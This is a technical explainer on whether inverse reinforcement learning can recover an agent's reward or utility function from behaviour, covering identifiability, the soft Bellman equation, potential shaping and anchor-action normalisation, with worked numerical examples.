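# Whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers a separable utility function from behaviour

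## The question and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what the agent wants. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step according to how good it is for the agent. The problem is difficult because behaviour depends on both what the agent wants and how well it plans, and the record shows only their combined effect.

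A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the planning fallacy, meaning that the student wanted to finish but misjudged the work. An observer who assumes the student plans well has to explain the missed deadline by the student's preferences, and conclude that the deadline never mattered much. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, and a wrong explanation can do harm. Shah and colleagues point out that a machine that attributes the episode to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

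### The terms

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) contains a smaller version of the student example. A student has a report due in a few days. Writing it takes one whole day and means missing that day's film. The student receives a reward when they submit the report.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices. It has states (which day it is, and whether the report exists yet), actions (write, or see the film) and transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect those chances. The reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to each state s and action a, such as 1 for seeing a film and 5 for handing in the report. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor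 of 0.9 a report worth 5 tomorrow counts for 4.5 tonight. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the agent's action in each state, such as "film every night but the last".

Many authors use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably. When the two are distinguished, a reward applies to a single step, while a utility function ranks whole outcomes by assigning them numbers. In sequential problems, the utility of an outcome is usually the discounted sum of its rewards. For example, if watching a film tonight has a reward of 1, finishing a report tomorrow has a reward of 5, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day, the utility of doing both is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

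A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected utility. A short-sighted planner ignores everything beyond the next day or two, and an overconfident one treats the most likely result of an action as more likely than it is. A planner-reward pair is any planner and reward function that together produce a given policy.

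In the missed-deadline example, the student goes to the film on the last evening with the report still unwritten. In one planner-reward pair, the planner is perfect and the report is worth 0.5. Writing it would bring 0.45 after discounting and the film brings 1, so the planner chooses the film. In another pair, the report is worth 5, but the planner works from the false belief that an hour at breakfast will be enough to write it. Under that belief, the expected value is 5.5 for the film and 4.5 for staying in, so this planner also chooses the film. Both pairs therefore predict the same behaviour, although the report is worth ten times as much in the second.

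Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy, or from a sample of the actions it produced. This requires an assumption about the planner, which Skalse and Abate (2023) call the behavioural model in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. Most algorithms assume that the agent is optimal, or optimal apart from some noise. One common version is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. If the student goes to the film on the last evening of every term, such an algorithm will infer the indifferent student, because its assumptions exclude one who is always wrong about breakfast.

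A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they narrow it to a set. Identifiability depends heavily on the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if nothing is assumed about the planner, even infinite data do not determine the reward. According to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), when an agent may have false beliefs and biases, a few observed actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

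### Where the question came from

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Skalse and Abate place inverse reinforcement learning in the same line of work, but note that research on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of them.

Control engineers normally start with a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system is running, and derive the control law that scores best. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started with the control law and asked for every index under which it would be the best. For linear systems with one control variable and quadratic penalties, he showed that a stable control law is optimal for some index exactly when its feedback never magnifies the effect of variations in the system's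 components. Some control laws in that class are therefore not optimal for any index, so calling a system optimal is informative.

Outside such a class, the word "optimal" can become empty. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied Kalman's method to people steering machines by hand. They noted that a suitable choice of loss function can make any control system "optimal", even an unstable one. To avoid this, they excluded in advance the definitions of optimality that no control engineer would accept. Their data on human operators were inconclusive, but most later methods also get an answer by ruling out, before looking at the data, rewards that would fit just as well.

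Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 1998. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), he already saw that it was ill-posed, because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy, and dealt with it by a heuristic, choosing the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. This selects one member of the set, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the agent's own reward function.

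### Why anyone wants the reward

Imitation learning copies the policy without inferring a reward. There are three main reasons to try to recover the reward, even though doing so is hard.

One is to do better than the person. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. A perfect copy of the student would miss the same deadlines, but a program that has learned that the report is worth 5 can start on Monday. This works only if the learned reward function leaves out the student's planning errors. If the program has learned that the report is worth 0.5, it will use its greater skill to see more films instead.

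Another is to act in new settings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of a learner that sees an expert's routes through a city but does not know the expert's reward function. If a bridge closes, a learner that has memorised the turns is of little use, but one that knows how the expert weighs time against distance can plan a detour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained in, while a reward can "in principle" carry over. The qualification is needed because demonstrations from one environment only partly determine the reward.

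The third reason is inspection. Ng and Russell wrote that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy, and people can read and dispute a short description. How far this holds depends on the reward function. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what is, to their knowledge, the largest published application. It fitted travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The fitted function has 360 million parameters, too many for a person to read through to find out what drivers want.

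Economists also distinguish between copying behaviour and inferring what produced it. A reduced-form model describes how often people in a given situation take a given action. A structural model is an attempt to infer the preferences and beliefs behind those actions. An estimated policy is a reduced-form model, and a reward function together with a discount factor and beliefs about the transitions is a structural one.

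The usual argument for structural models is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their decision rules to their circumstances, so when a government changes the circumstances, the rules change too, and a model that only summarises the old behaviour may predict the new behaviour poorly. Reduced-form models can still work when past data contain enough variation of the relevant kind, but sometimes the data do not. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence about the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. Gillingham and colleagues found that a lower tax on new cars combined with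 a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Denmark had not tried this policy, and the predictions are only as accurate as the estimated preferences. Rawat and Rust warn that if the estimates mix up what drivers want with the circumstances they drive in, a structural model can fail in a new environment just as a reduced-form one does.

### Three questions that come apart

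The claim that a system has learned what the student wants could be about determination, storage or transfer. Determination means that no other utility function would have fitted the data equally well. Storage means that the learner holds the utility as a component one could point to. Transfer means that the utility still gives the right answers when the environment changes. A utility might be called separable in any of these senses, and people often assume that one implies the others.

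Separate storage is the easiest form of separability to achieve and the least informative. A modular learner stores an explicit reward or utility and passes it to a separate planner. Suppose the student sees the film on 80% of free evenings and writes on the other 20%. The program can store the logarithms of those frequencies, −0.22 for the film and −1.61 for writing, as its "rewards" and pass them to a Boltzmann-rational planner, which takes exponentials and gets back 80% and 20%. Rawat and Rust point out that this trick is always available and always fits perfectly, although the stored numbers generally differ from the true rewards.

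For a Boltzmann-rational planner, the value of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its action values. In this program the exponentials are probabilities, which sum to 1, so every state has a value of zero and where an action leads makes no difference. The program has a reward function, a planner and a clean interface between them, but it contains only the old policy. If the university ruled that missing a report meant repeating the whole course, the program would still predict films at 80%.

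The opposite case is an end-to-end learner, a system trained to predict or choose actions directly, with no component designated as the utility. Suppose a neural network has seen students in many courses and, in every course, acts just as a Boltzmann-rational student would if the report were worth 5. Cao and colleagues proved that, for Boltzmann-rational agents, the policies from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to an added constant. The proof uses only the policies and the environments, not the agent's internals. The network's behaviour would therefore determine a reward function, up to that constant, even if nobody could find anything like a 5 among its weights.

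*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's behavioural objective from the objective it represents internally and uses to search among its options. The behavioural objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's actions. Some systems have no internal objective, but arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioural one, since its behaviour fits a reward function that gives 1 for doing what a bottle cap does and 0 otherwise. The existence of a reward function that fits a thing's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the thing is pursuing anything.

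Transfer can fail even when storage is not in dispute. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead the agent to different places. The agent may have clearly represented one of them all along, but an observer could not tell which from the training record.

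Determination is also neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Rawat and Rust, citing work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, note that some predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so those predictions are unaffected if the reward is only partially identifiable. And a correct reward function can still produce bad decisions if the planner uses a poor model of the new environment.

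In the demanding sense, a utility function is separable if it can be determined independently of the agent's planner and beliefs and carried unchanged into a new setting. Observations of the student cannot establish whether some module stores this function, which is a question about the student's design.

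## What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Suppose an observer knows the environment's transition probabilities, an agent's discount factor, and, after watching for long enough, the agent's exact policy. The observer also knows how the agent plans, which rules out explanations such as false beliefs or short-sightedness. The observer still cannot determine the reward function, but can work out mathematically exactly which reward functions remain possible.

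### An agent that makes no mistakes

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes a perfect planner and, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward that depends only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting condition. The agent collects the current state's reward whatever it does, so its action can only affect what comes next. The observed action is therefore optimal exactly when the next states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A state's value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, which is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each comparison between two actions is thus a linear inequality in those rewards, and the candidate reward functions are those that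 satisfy every inequality.

Constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities. With a reward of zero in every state, for example, each inequality reads 0 ≥ 0. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. More data of the same kind can't narrow the solutions to a single reward function.

If rewards can also depend on actions, there are more degenerate solutions. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action and zero for any other. If the positive value is 1 in every state, the observed policy is optimal in any environment, and an observer who infers this reward attributes to the agent only a desire to do what it already does.

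A small example shows how little a perfect planner's behaviour reveals. A person at home can walk or rest. Walking gives a reward of −1 and leads to a gym, which gives 2 per period forever. Resting gives 0 and leads to a sofa, which gives 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.5, so the gym is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 to someone who has just arrived. From home, walking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 and resting is worth 0, so a perfect planner always walks.

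They would also walk every time if the gym were worth 1.1 or 1,000 per period. Even an observer who already knew the disutility of the walk and the value of the sofa would learn only that the gym is worth more than 1 per period.

### The soft Bellman equation

An agent that sometimes chooses the worse option reveals more about its rewards. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same rewards walks with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. How often the person walks depends on the gap in reward between the two options, so an observer who knows the rewards for the walk itself and the sofa can work out that the gym is worth exactly 2. The zero reward no longer fits, since it would make walking and resting equally likely. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that, contrary to the common view, constant rewards cannot explain every behaviour in the maximum-entropy framework,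 which gives rise to agents like this one.

To see what remains open, one has to write down how such an agent values its options. Let β be the discount factor, and let Q(s, a), the Q-value, be the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is its value, and E is the average over the next states the action might lead to. The remaining task is to find V for an agent whose choices are partly random.

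One derivation, which Rawat and Rust trace to econometrics, supposes that the randomness comes from something the observer can't see. Each period, every action carries a private bonus or penalty with an average of zero, such as a sore knee or a friend at the gym. The agent sees these shocks and picks the action with the highest total. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a convenient property. The probability that a Gumbel variable centred on m falls below x is exp(−e^(m−x)). The probability that several independent ones all fall below x is the product of such terms, and this product has the same form, with m replaced by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the separate centres. The largest of several Gumbel variables is therefore another Gumbel variable. Its average is the value of a state:

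V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Substituting the formula for Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp( r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] )

The ordinary Bellman equation, for a perfect planner without shocks, has a maximum where the soft Bellman equation has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With two actions, the two differ by at most log 2, or about 0.69. In the gym example, the maximum at home is 1 and the soft value is log(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.31.

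The equation has exactly one solution for any reward function. If two guesses at V differ by at most some amount, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most β times that amount, so repeated substitution brings every guess to the same answer. The same Gumbel calculation gives the choice probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Each reward function thus leads to exactly one policy. The observer has to go in the other direction.

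*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses "Boltzmann-rational" only for an agent that values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on, and calls the agent described here a maximal causal entropy agent. The two are the same in the gym example because the person has no further choices after leaving home. The ambiguity described next has the same form for both.

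### One free number per state

Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. In the example, log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, which is the difference between the Q-values of walking and resting. The observer cannot recover the level of the Q-values from these probabilities, because if both options at home were worth 100 more, the person would still walk 73% of the time.

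Cao and colleagues compare the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent values in the policy. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the observer has 30 numbers from which to work out 40 rewards.

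Their theorem identifies the free numbers with the values of the states. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′)]

With f as the reward and v as the value, the exponent in the soft Bellman equation becomes log π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities sum to 1 over actions, so the exponentials sum to exp v(s) and the equation holds.

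The true reward r has the same form, with the true value V in place of v. Subtracting one from the other, and writing h for V − v, gives the full set of rewards that fit:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Every choice of h gives a reward function that produces the same policy, and no other reward functions do. Changing the reward in this way is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. The agent gains βh(s′) when it heads to a new state s′ and loses h(s′) one period later, when it leaves. The loss is discounted by β, so the two cancel. Over a whole sequence of steps, all the added terms cancel except −h for the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot change.

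### Closing the gym

If h(gym) = 4 and h is zero for home and the sofa, the reward for walking becomes −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1, and the reward for each period at the gym becomes 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0. Someone with the original reward dislikes the walk and likes the gym, while someone with the new reward likes the walk and doesn't care about the gym, but both walk 73% of the time.

Now the gym closes, and walking leads only to the sofa. Under the original reward, walking is worth −1 and resting 0, so the person should walk with probability 0.27. Under the shaped reward, walking is still worth +1 and the probability stays at 0.73. Other values of h(gym) give other answers:

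| h(gym) | Reward for walking | Reward per period at the gym | Chance of walking, gym open | Chance of walking, gym closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 0 (original) | −1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 8 | +3 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Different choices of h(gym) can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in the last column. We therefore cannot predict how often the person will walk once the gym has closed, however long we observe them with it open. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the general problem: the rewards that explain the same demonstrations form a "feasible set", and its members may lead to different policies in new settings.

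In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when nothing is assumed about the environment. The five different forecasts that shaping gives for the closed gym appear to contradict the first result.

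The 1999 theorem defines reward over a whole transition, including the state where the agent ends up. Shaping then makes the walk to the gym worth +1 and leaves a walk to the sofa at −1, because h(sofa) is zero. When the gym closes, this reward correctly predicts 0.27. The rewards in the table instead give walking a single number, which includes the value of the place where walking used to lead.

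The observer can't solve the problem by recording rewards for whole transitions. Going from home to the sofa was impossible while the gym was open, so any reward for that transition fits the data equally well. Once the gym closes, it is the only transition available. Skalse and colleagues call the general form of this freedom in choosing rewards S′-redistribution. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same, and the rewards for impossible outcomes can change freely.

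The distinction also matters for measuring how good a learned reward is. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance called EPIC, which ignores changes to the reward that never alter the optimal policy. A small distance limits regret, the value lost by following the learned reward's best policy, even if the dynamics change. We would want this guarantee for the closed gym, but computing the distance requires the true reward, which behaviour in one environment can't supply.

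### The policy as its own reward

The simplest choice in Cao and colleagues' formula is v = 0 for every state. The last two terms are then zero, which leaves log π(a|s), the same reward that the program in the film example stored. This choice corresponds to h = V, which moves all the future value that an action leads to into the reward for the action itself.

In the gym example, this reward is −0.31 for walking, −1.31 for resting and 0 for everything else. The shaped reward with h(gym) = 4 is the same function with 1.31 added to both actions at home, so the two make the same forecast. Both represent the habit of walking as a preference for walking, and they still predict it with probability 0.73 after the gym closes.

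Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning that fits a policy directly to demonstrations, usually by choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies, multiplied by the temperature. The equivalence holds for finite samples as well as unlimited data. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore return a reward function that contains no information beyond the policy.

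The algorithm can add information only by limiting the rewards it considers. For example, a researcher might require the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features such as time, distance and cost. The log-policy reward usually won't fit that form, so the requirement can exclude it. Such limits are assumptions about the agent, and Cao and colleagues find that some popular methods contain an unstated one. In their analysis, methods that assume a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

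### Two literatures with one result

Economists and machine learning researchers came to this result separately. The economists' model, dynamic discrete choice, grew out of Daniel McFadden's 1970s work on single choices, which John Rust extended to sequences in 1987. Rawat and Rust cite Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) for the finding that choices alone do not determine preferences. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving both that shaping leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and that it is essentially the only change to the reward that does so.

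In machine learning, the 1999 paper on policy invariance is about reward shaping, specifically which changes a designer can make to a known reward function without changing the best policy. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, gives the same choice probabilities as the economists' models but doesn't use their shocks. It looks for the most random policy that matches certain averages in the demonstrations. In 2021, Cao and colleagues described the full set of equivalent rewards for this kind of agent.

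Kang proves that an agent with mean-zero Gumbel shocks and an agent that values randomness for its own sake have identical Q-values and policies if they share the same rewards, discount factor and dynamics, and the scale of the shocks matches the weight on randomness. We therefore can't tell the two models apart from any record of states and actions.

The two readings differ on why the person rests on some days. In the economists' reading, the person never errs, so resting was the better choice on those days, perhaps because of the sore knee. In the other, which Rawat and Rust attribute to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, random choices are mistakes in optimisation.

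The difference determines whether a machine that makes the person walk every time would help or harm them. If the rests were mistakes, the machine raises the person's average payoff from 0.73 to 1. If the rests were responses to private shocks, the machine lowers it from 1.31 to 1 by ignoring the knee. Specifying the reward function completely would not settle which reading is right, because both use the same one.

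### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues consider the data sufficient for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number passes the test for a perfect planner because its best policy stays the same in every environment. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational at a known temperature, the observer can infer the scale from its behaviour. Doubling the rewards in the gym example would raise the chance of walking from 0.73 to 0.88. If the temperature is unknown, the observer can double it along with the rewards without changing any prediction. Scale would matter for a different use of the rewards, deciding whether the gym means more to one person than to another.

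Adding a constant to every reward also never affects a choice, in any environment, because it raises the value of every option by the same amount. This holds only if the constant applies everywhere. If resting ends the process and no rewards arrive afterwards, adding 1 per period favours walking, because only the walker keeps collecting it, and the chance of walking rises to 0.88. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the process has ended.

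General shaping passes the test as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Under every reward in the table, walking is the better option while the gym is open, so a perfect planner would choose the same policy from any of them, even the log-policy reward. Any of these rewards is therefore enough to do better than the person in a familiar environment, provided the person's deviations are mistakes.

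An observer can also predict how the person will respond to some changes. Suppose a new charge for walking lowers its value to the person by 0.5 units of reward. The reduction applies in every row, and the predicted chance of walking falls to 0.62 in each. An observer who knows how much the charge matters to the person can make this forecast without knowing whether they enjoy the walk or the gym.

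The test fails when actions start to lead somewhere new, as they do when the gym closes, or when the agent's patience changes. If the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the original reward makes the gym worth 20 and walking worth 17, so the person will almost certainly walk. With h(gym) = 4, the gym is worth nothing and the chance of walking stays at 0.73. With h(gym) = 8, the person will almost certainly rest to avoid the gym.

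Both failures occur because behaviour in a single environment reveals only the sum of an action's immediate reward and the discounted value of where it leads, not how much each contributes. Observing behaviour in a second environment can separate the two. In this example, the person's choices after the gym closes would be enough to show which row of the table is theirs.

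## Observations and assumptions that pin the reward down

When the gym closes, walking and resting both lead to the sofa. The sofa's value counts equally for both actions, so any preference between them must come from their immediate rewards. The person walks 27% of the time and rests 73% of the time. The log-odds of walking are log(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, so r(walk) − r(rest) ≈ −1.

With that number, the observer can return to the data from the open gym, where the log-odds were +1. Those log-odds equal the difference in immediate rewards plus the discount factor times the difference in value between the gym and the sofa. Since 1 = −1 + 0.5 × 4, the gym must be worth 4 more than the sofa. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward that arrives in every period is worth twice its size, so the gym's reward is 2 higher than the sofa's. Of the five rows in the earlier table, only the original reward fits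 both sets of data.

### How different the second environment must be

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a Boltzmann-rational agent who has the same reward function in two environments. The observer knows the temperature, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. Their formula for the rewards that fit a policy applies in each environment, and setting the two versions equal eliminates the reward. This leaves linear equations whose only unknowns are the state values in the two environments.

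These equations have a useful solution if the environments are "value-distinguishing". To state the condition, let w and w̃ be adjustments to the two sets of state values, and let the other tildes mark the second environment's discount factor and transitions. The adjustments go unnoticed if, for every state and action,

w(s) − β E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − β̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

The pair is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is constant across states. In that case, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

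Closing the gym does not quite meet this condition. When the discount factor stays the same, a shaped reward that fits the first environment also fits the second if every action with a new destination leads to the same average potential as before. The closure changed one destination, from the gym to the sofa, so those two places must have equal potential, but the potential of home is still free. The observer can still add any number to both rewards at home without adding it elsewhere. This does not affect the person's choices, because they leave home once and never return, but it would if they could go home from the sofa. In an environment with n states and no randomness, at least n − 1 actions must change their destination to remove all such freedom.

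The theorem also allows that no reward fits both policies. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 equations and only 20 unknowns, so if an agent's tastes changed between the two environments, the equations will usually have no solution. The small gym example has too few choices to provide this check.

Observing more than two environments can help. Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh (2016), who showed that for perfect planners, a suitable choice of environments determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Rawat and Rust report a result by Rolland and colleagues (2022) that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the learned reward transfers to new environments even when the data do not fully determine it. For instance, suppose that walking in the gym example now leads to the gym half the time and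 to the sofa otherwise. Walking is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 more than resting, so the person should walk 50% of the time, whatever number the observer adds to the rewards at home.

### Patience and deadlines

A second person can take the place of a second environment if they have the same tastes but more patience. With a discount factor of 0.6, the gym's extra reward of 2 per period is worth 5 in total, and 0.6 × 5 = 3 from home. The log-odds of walking are then −1 + 3 = 2, and this person walks 88% of the time. Writing d for r(walk) − r(rest) and g for the gym's reward above the sofa's, the observer has two equations:

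d + g = 1 for the less patient person

d + 1.5g = 2 for the more patient one

The only solution is g = 2 and d = −1.

Cao and colleagues cover this case with the same theorem and condition, so two discount factors are not always enough. For example, if every action led to the same place, patience would have no effect on behaviour. They also warn that estimation errors can grow when the equations are nearly redundant. With the more patient person's discount factor at 0.6, an error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds shifts the estimate of g by 0.2. If that discount factor were 0.51, the same error would shift the estimate by about 2.5, which is more than the true value.

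The method depends on the two people having the same reward function. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 and a gym reward of 3 would also walk 88% of the time, so an observer who had only the walking rates could not tell this person from the patient one. But the observer may not need to know the discount factors in advance. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and discount factors.

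A deadline can provide similar information about one person. Suppose the person's gym membership is about to expire, and their earlier choices no longer matter once it does. If it expires before they could use the gym, they walk 27% of the time, as when the gym is closed. With one period left at the gym, the log-odds of walking rise by 1 (the discount factor of 0.5 times the gym's reward of 2) to 0, and they walk 50% of the time. With two periods left, the log-odds rise by a further 0.5, and they walk 62% of the time. The 27% rate gives the disutility of the walk. The second increase divided by the first gives the discount factor, and the first increase divided by the discount factor gives the gym's reward.

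*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses tasks with deadlines in environments without randomness, where the reward function stays the same over time. In such an environment, a Boltzmann-rational agent follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Comparing how often the agent follows different paths from the same starting point therefore gives the differences between their total rewards. The paper calls this weak identifiability.

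The second step is to work out the reward of each state-action pair from the totals, which the paper calls strong identifiability. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only what was bought and the total, which is possible if the receipts differ enough, but not if two items always appear together. The paper puts the number of visits to each state-action pair in a matrix, with one row per path. Without discounting, the observer can solve for the individual rewards, up to a constant, if the matrix has full rank. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for testing whether an environment is identifiable.

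According to Rawat and Rust's summary, strong identifiability requires the environment to be coverable and aperiodic. Coverable means that, for some number T, the agent could be at any state-action pair after exactly T steps. Aperiodic means that the lengths of the environment's possible cycles have no common factor above 1. The second condition fails for a nurse on a fixed rota that alternates between day and night shifts. At a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to every reward on day shifts and subtracting 2 from every reward on night shifts would leave the nurse's choices unchanged.

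Randomness can prevent even weak identifiability. In the paper's counterexample, every action leads to a completely random state. An agent may find one state far better than the rest but can do nothing to reach it, so it picks actions at random, as an indifferent agent would. Cao and colleagues extend the finite-horizon result to random environments where the agent has enough control. The extension holds if conditions like those above are met, each state offers as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states, and the observer knows the reward at the deadline.

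### Assuming a simpler reward

Researchers often have data from only one environment, with no deadline and no second person. They can still arrive at a single reward function by restricting which ones they consider.

One common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, as in some adversarial methods for learning transferable rewards. In the open gym example, this makes walking and resting equally pleasant, so the gym's value must account for all of the log-odds. The gym's inferred reward is then 1 above the sofa's, as in the third row of the earlier table, and the forecast for the closed gym is 50% instead of 27%. Data from the open gym can't show that this assumption is wrong. Data from larger environments sometimes can, because a state-only reward exists only if the policy satisfies a system with more equations than unknowns, as Cao and colleagues show.

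Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents whose rewards may change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, since every state now has a free number at every time step. They choose a reward function that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, then starting a new period. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

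The expiring membership illustrates this preference. Walking rates of 62%, 50% and 27% fit a person with constant tastes and a deadline, but they also fit a person who gets nothing from the gym and enjoys the walk less each day. The algorithm would choose constant tastes, which is usually sensible but would be wrong if the person really was tiring of the walk.

Shehab and colleagues also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the rewards for one time step, the smallest number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they use a convex approximation. Neither kind of simplicity guarantees that the answer is unique or that it is the agent's own reward.

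### Anchor actions

Economists usually choose a reward function by normalisation. They pick one action in every state, the anchor action, and assume that they know its reward. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor is to replace the engine. Rawat and Rust describe Lee, Sudhir and Wang's (2026) study of serial fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero.

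Kang gives a proof, originally due to Magnac and Thesmar, that this determines every other reward. It starts from the same formula, rearranged to give the value of a state:

V(s) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] − log π(a|s)

The reward for the anchor action is known, so the state values are the only unknowns. There is one equation for each state, and repeated substitution leads to a single solution, as it did for the soft Bellman equation. The observer can then use these values in the same formula to find the reward for every other action.

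To apply this to the gym, suppose the person can now leave. In each period there, they either train, for a reward of 2, or go to the sofa for good. Leaving is embarrassing, so its reward is −2, and they leave in only about one period in 400. The value of the gym is the reward for leaving minus log(1/400), or the reward for leaving plus about 6. One analyst knows about the embarrassment, while another assumes that leaving has a reward of zero, as many studies do with an exit option. Both correctly set the rewards for resting and for the sofa to zero.

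| | Leaving set to −2 (true) | Leaving set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gym | 4 | 6 |
| Reward for training | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for walking | −1 | −2 |
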